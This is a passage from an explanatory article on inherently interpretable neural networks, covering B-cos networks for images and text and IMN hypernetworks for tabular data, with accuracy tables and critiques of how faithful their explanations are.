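Larger weights can increase the output of an ordinary unit, but the output of a B-cos unit can't exceed $\lVert x\rVert$ and reaches this limit only if the weights point in exactly the same direction as the input. Training the network to give the correct class a high score therefore pushes the units in every layer to align with the inputs typical of that class.

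In the earlier example, cats have features (3, 1) and dogs have features (3, −1), and an ordinary classifier can separate them with the weights (0, 1). If a B-cos unit's weights instead point in the same direction as the cats' features, cats get the maximum output of 3.16, while dogs get 2.02 with $B = 2$ and 0.34 with $B = 10$. A larger $B$ thus makes it easier for weights to resemble a typical cat and still tell cats from dogs.

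### From many layers to one linear map

Two linear layers in a row always merge into one. If $a = 0.5x_1 + 0.2x_2$, $b = 0.1x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and the output is $0.8a - 0.5b$, substitution gives $0.35x_1 - 0.04x_2$. For a given image, all the cosines in a B-cos network are known numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a known matrix and all the layers merge:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

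Here $a_j$ is the input to layer $j$. Each row of $W(x)$ belongs to one class and has a weight for every pixel value, so one can display it as a picture. With enough alignment, the picture resembles the object.

Ordinary ReLU networks can be rewritten in nearly the same form, $W(x)x + b(x)$ for each input, where $b(x)$ comes from the biases, the constants that the units add. But their weights are not trained to align with the input, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graph neural networks, points out that they generally can't be interpreted in the same way.

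B-cos networks for images also leave out the biases, because a map of pixel contributions would not show them. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested small networks that kept their biases, and in some of them the biases accounted for most of the difference in score between the two leading classes. Some networks without biases learned a substitute, using the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes. The maps showed this correctly but were hard to read, so the researchers changed the training targets to discourage this use of the edges.

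Another problem is that black pixels usually have the value zero, so they contribute nothing whatever their weights are. B-cos networks therefore receive each colour value $r$ together with $1-r$, which lets black pixels contribute as much as white ones.

### Accuracy and localization

In the original experiments on ImageNet, the B-cos version of VGG-11 was 0.6 points more accurate than the ordinary network, and three other architectures lost 1.1 to 1.9 points. Longer training closed the gap for one of them, DenseNet-121. The extra calculations made the networks up to 60% slower.

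Böhle and colleagues tested the maps by arranging nine images of different classes in a 3-by-3 grid and measuring how much of the positive evidence for each class fell in the cell showing that class. An even spread would give 11%. In the 2023 experiments, the figure was 90% for the B-cos ResNet-50's own maps. For integrated gradients, a popular post-hoc method, it was about 58% on the same network and 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

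This test is fairer than checking the map against boxes drawn around objects. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, highlighting the water still counts as correct because it is in the duck's cell. But the grids contain only images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, and the score doesn't measure whether the map picks out the right pixels within a cell.

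The high scores depend on alignment as well as exactness. A network with $B = 1$ and no biases also has an exact map, but Böhle and colleagues found that its maps localized much worse. Raising $B$ strengthens alignment but slightly reduces accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$.

Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still mislead people about what would happen if the input changed. For example, if a B-cos unit with $B = 2$ has weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the cosine between them is 0.6 and the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second input was lowering the output by 1.2 by reducing the cosine that scales the weights, even though its listed contribution is 0.

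### Converting trained networks

Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert existing ones. They set $B$ to 2, remove the biases and continue training. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, including results for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and mix information between them by attention:

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
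|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Conversion most helped the tiny transformer, which had lost 10 points when trained from scratch as a B-cos network. Five of the 12 converted networks beat the originals, but they had also received extra training, which may explain the gains.

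The second row is less favourable to conversion than Arya and colleagues suggest. They compare the converted network's 77.3% with 75.9% for a B-cos network that had the shorter training. The 79.5% in the table, from Böhle and colleagues' 2023 paper, is for a B-cos ResNet-50 that had the longer training. The converted network is therefore 3.6 points less accurate than the original, while the B-cos network trained from scratch for longer is only 1.4 points less accurate.

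Removing the biases was important for the maps. A converted ResNet-18 that kept its biases scored 47% on the grid test, and one without them scored 88%. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 71.2% and 71.5%.

For a given input, the attention weights are known numbers, so an attention layer is one more matrix in the product that forms the linear map. The map then includes the effect of attention but doesn't explain why one patch got a larger attention weight than another. It also includes the effect of the cosines in a B-cos layer without explaining their values.

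In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT, a 2018 language model, into a B-cos model that classifies texts. Each word's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the numbers that represent it. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews.

To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues masked the words with the largest contributions and measured how far the model's confidence fell. They also joined texts of different classes and measured how much of the evidence for each class fell in the right part, as in the grid test. The table compares the B-cos explanations with the best post-hoc method for each entry:

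| Measure (higher is better) | News | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking: B-cos explanation | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Masking: best post-hoc method, same B-cos model | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Masking: best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Joined texts: B-cos explanation | 87.9 | 70.3 | 77.6 |
| Joined texts: best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 71.3 | 67.2 |

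The second row is the best evidence for the B-cos explanations because, unlike SoftCAM's masking test, it compares methods on the same model. Wang and colleagues say their explanations are consistently more faithful, but a post-hoc method for ordinary BERT did slightly better on joined film reviews. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the same design to image generators.

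### A linear model for each row of a table

For tabular data, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another model. Their design, the IMN, works in three steps:

1. A deep network reads all the features of a case.
2. It outputs one weight per feature and an intercept. (With several classes, it outputs a set for each class.)
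3. The model multiplies the weights by the features and adds the intercept. For classification, it turns the totals into probabilities.

Training adjusts the deep network to minimise the prediction error plus $\lambda\sum_j |w_j(x)|$, a lasso penalty that favours having few non-zero weights. Each feature is rescaled to have an average of zero, so average blood pressure contributes zero to a patient's prediction, whatever its weight.

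Kadra and colleagues tested the IMN on 35 classification datasets. By average rank, it came just behind CatBoost and an ordinary network of the same design, though the differences were not statistically significant. It did significantly better than logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. It also did significantly better than NAMs on the 18 two-class datasets where the researchers could run NAMs.

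They also tested the explanations on three artificial datasets, using five measures of quality. The IMN and Kernel SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates Shapley values, were each best or tied for best in 7 of the 15 comparisons. When the true function was linear, the IMN's contributions had a correlation of 0.999 with the true Shapley values. On a non-linear function, the correlation was 0.741, against 0.999 for Kernel SHAP. The IMN's explanations are much faster to compute, because they need only one pass through the network.

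### When the penalty favours the wrong weights

Hammer and colleagues argue that the lasso penalty makes the IMN's explanations worse. For a given total, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest absolute value. At the point (2, 4), the correct weights 1 and 3 have a penalty of 4, while the weights 0 and 3.5 give the same total with a penalty of 3.5. The penalty wouldn't favour the weights in the paper's own example, 7 and 0, because their penalty is 7. The intercept counts as a feature with the value 1, so if all the features are smaller than 1 in size, the penalty is smallest when the intercept supplies the whole total.

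This is close to what happened when Hammer and colleagues trained an IMN on the function $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with a little noise. For one test case, with $x_1 = -0.095$ and $x_2 = -0.333$, the results were:

| | True local effect | IMN | IMN with fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight of $x_1$ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight of $x_2$ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |

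The IMN predicts 0.59 for this case, close to the true value of 0.60, but judging by its weights, neither feature matters. The model uses these weights to compute its prediction, so it passes Gao and colleagues' test for intrinsic interpretability. However, all the information about the features is in the intercept, which comes from the opaque network. The problem was less severe with a different deep network, which gave weights of 0.49 and 0.70, much closer to the truth.

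The remedy in the last column is to require that the weights for a case also work for similar cases. During training, a program creates $K$ artificial points $\tilde x_k$ between the case $x$ and others with similar outcomes, and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(\tilde x_k) - w_0(x) - w(x)\cdot\tilde x_k\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero if the linear model for $x$ matches the full network's predictions at those points. Adding the penalty hardly changed the prediction error on the artificial function. On benchmark data, the new weights predicted the network's response to small changes far better than those from the IMN or from LIME, the usual method for fitting a linear approximation. But the training penalty measures nearly the same thing. On the other measures, which compare how methods rank the features, the new version was usually no better than LIME or SHAP.

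When features interact, multiplying each feature by its slope does not give good contributions, even if the slopes are correct. At the point (2, 2), the function above equals 9 and its slope is 3 for each feature, so the contributions are 6 and 6 and the intercept must be −3. But the function equals 1 when both features are zero, so the intercept isn't the prediction for an average case. The slopes describe the effect of a small change in each feature, but they don't divide the whole prediction fairly between the features.

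### Explaining one prediction or describing the whole model

In the pneumonia GAM, one plot showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk for everybody. A linear model for a single patient shows only how asthma affected that patient's score. The weight might be −0.3 for one patient and +0.4 for another, and no curve or tree shows when it changes. A doctor could look at the weights for every patient in the records, but a new patient with an unusual combination of features might get quite different weights. The network also has no single asthma term to set to zero.

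The weights computed for one input may not even classify similar inputs correctly. Kadra and colleagues trained an IMN on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, and it classified every point correctly. They then used the linear model for each point to classify its neighbours. These linear models got 84% right on the 10 nearest points from each class, and 77% on the 200 nearest.

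Kadra and colleagues describe the whole model by averaging the size of each feature's contributions over the dataset. In a task of telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, this method correctly ranked odour first, since odour alone is enough for over 98.5% accuracy. But the average size doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. A feature that adds 0.3 for half the inputs and subtracts 0.3 for the rest gets the same rank as one that adds 0.3 for every input.

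Sometimes a single linear model is good enough. Hammer and colleagues compared methods on seven datasets that they chose because standard methods do relatively poorly on them. Logistic regression, which uses the same weights for every case, had an average AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.808 for the IMN, 0.818 for the IMN with the fidelity penalty and 0.829 for CatBoost.
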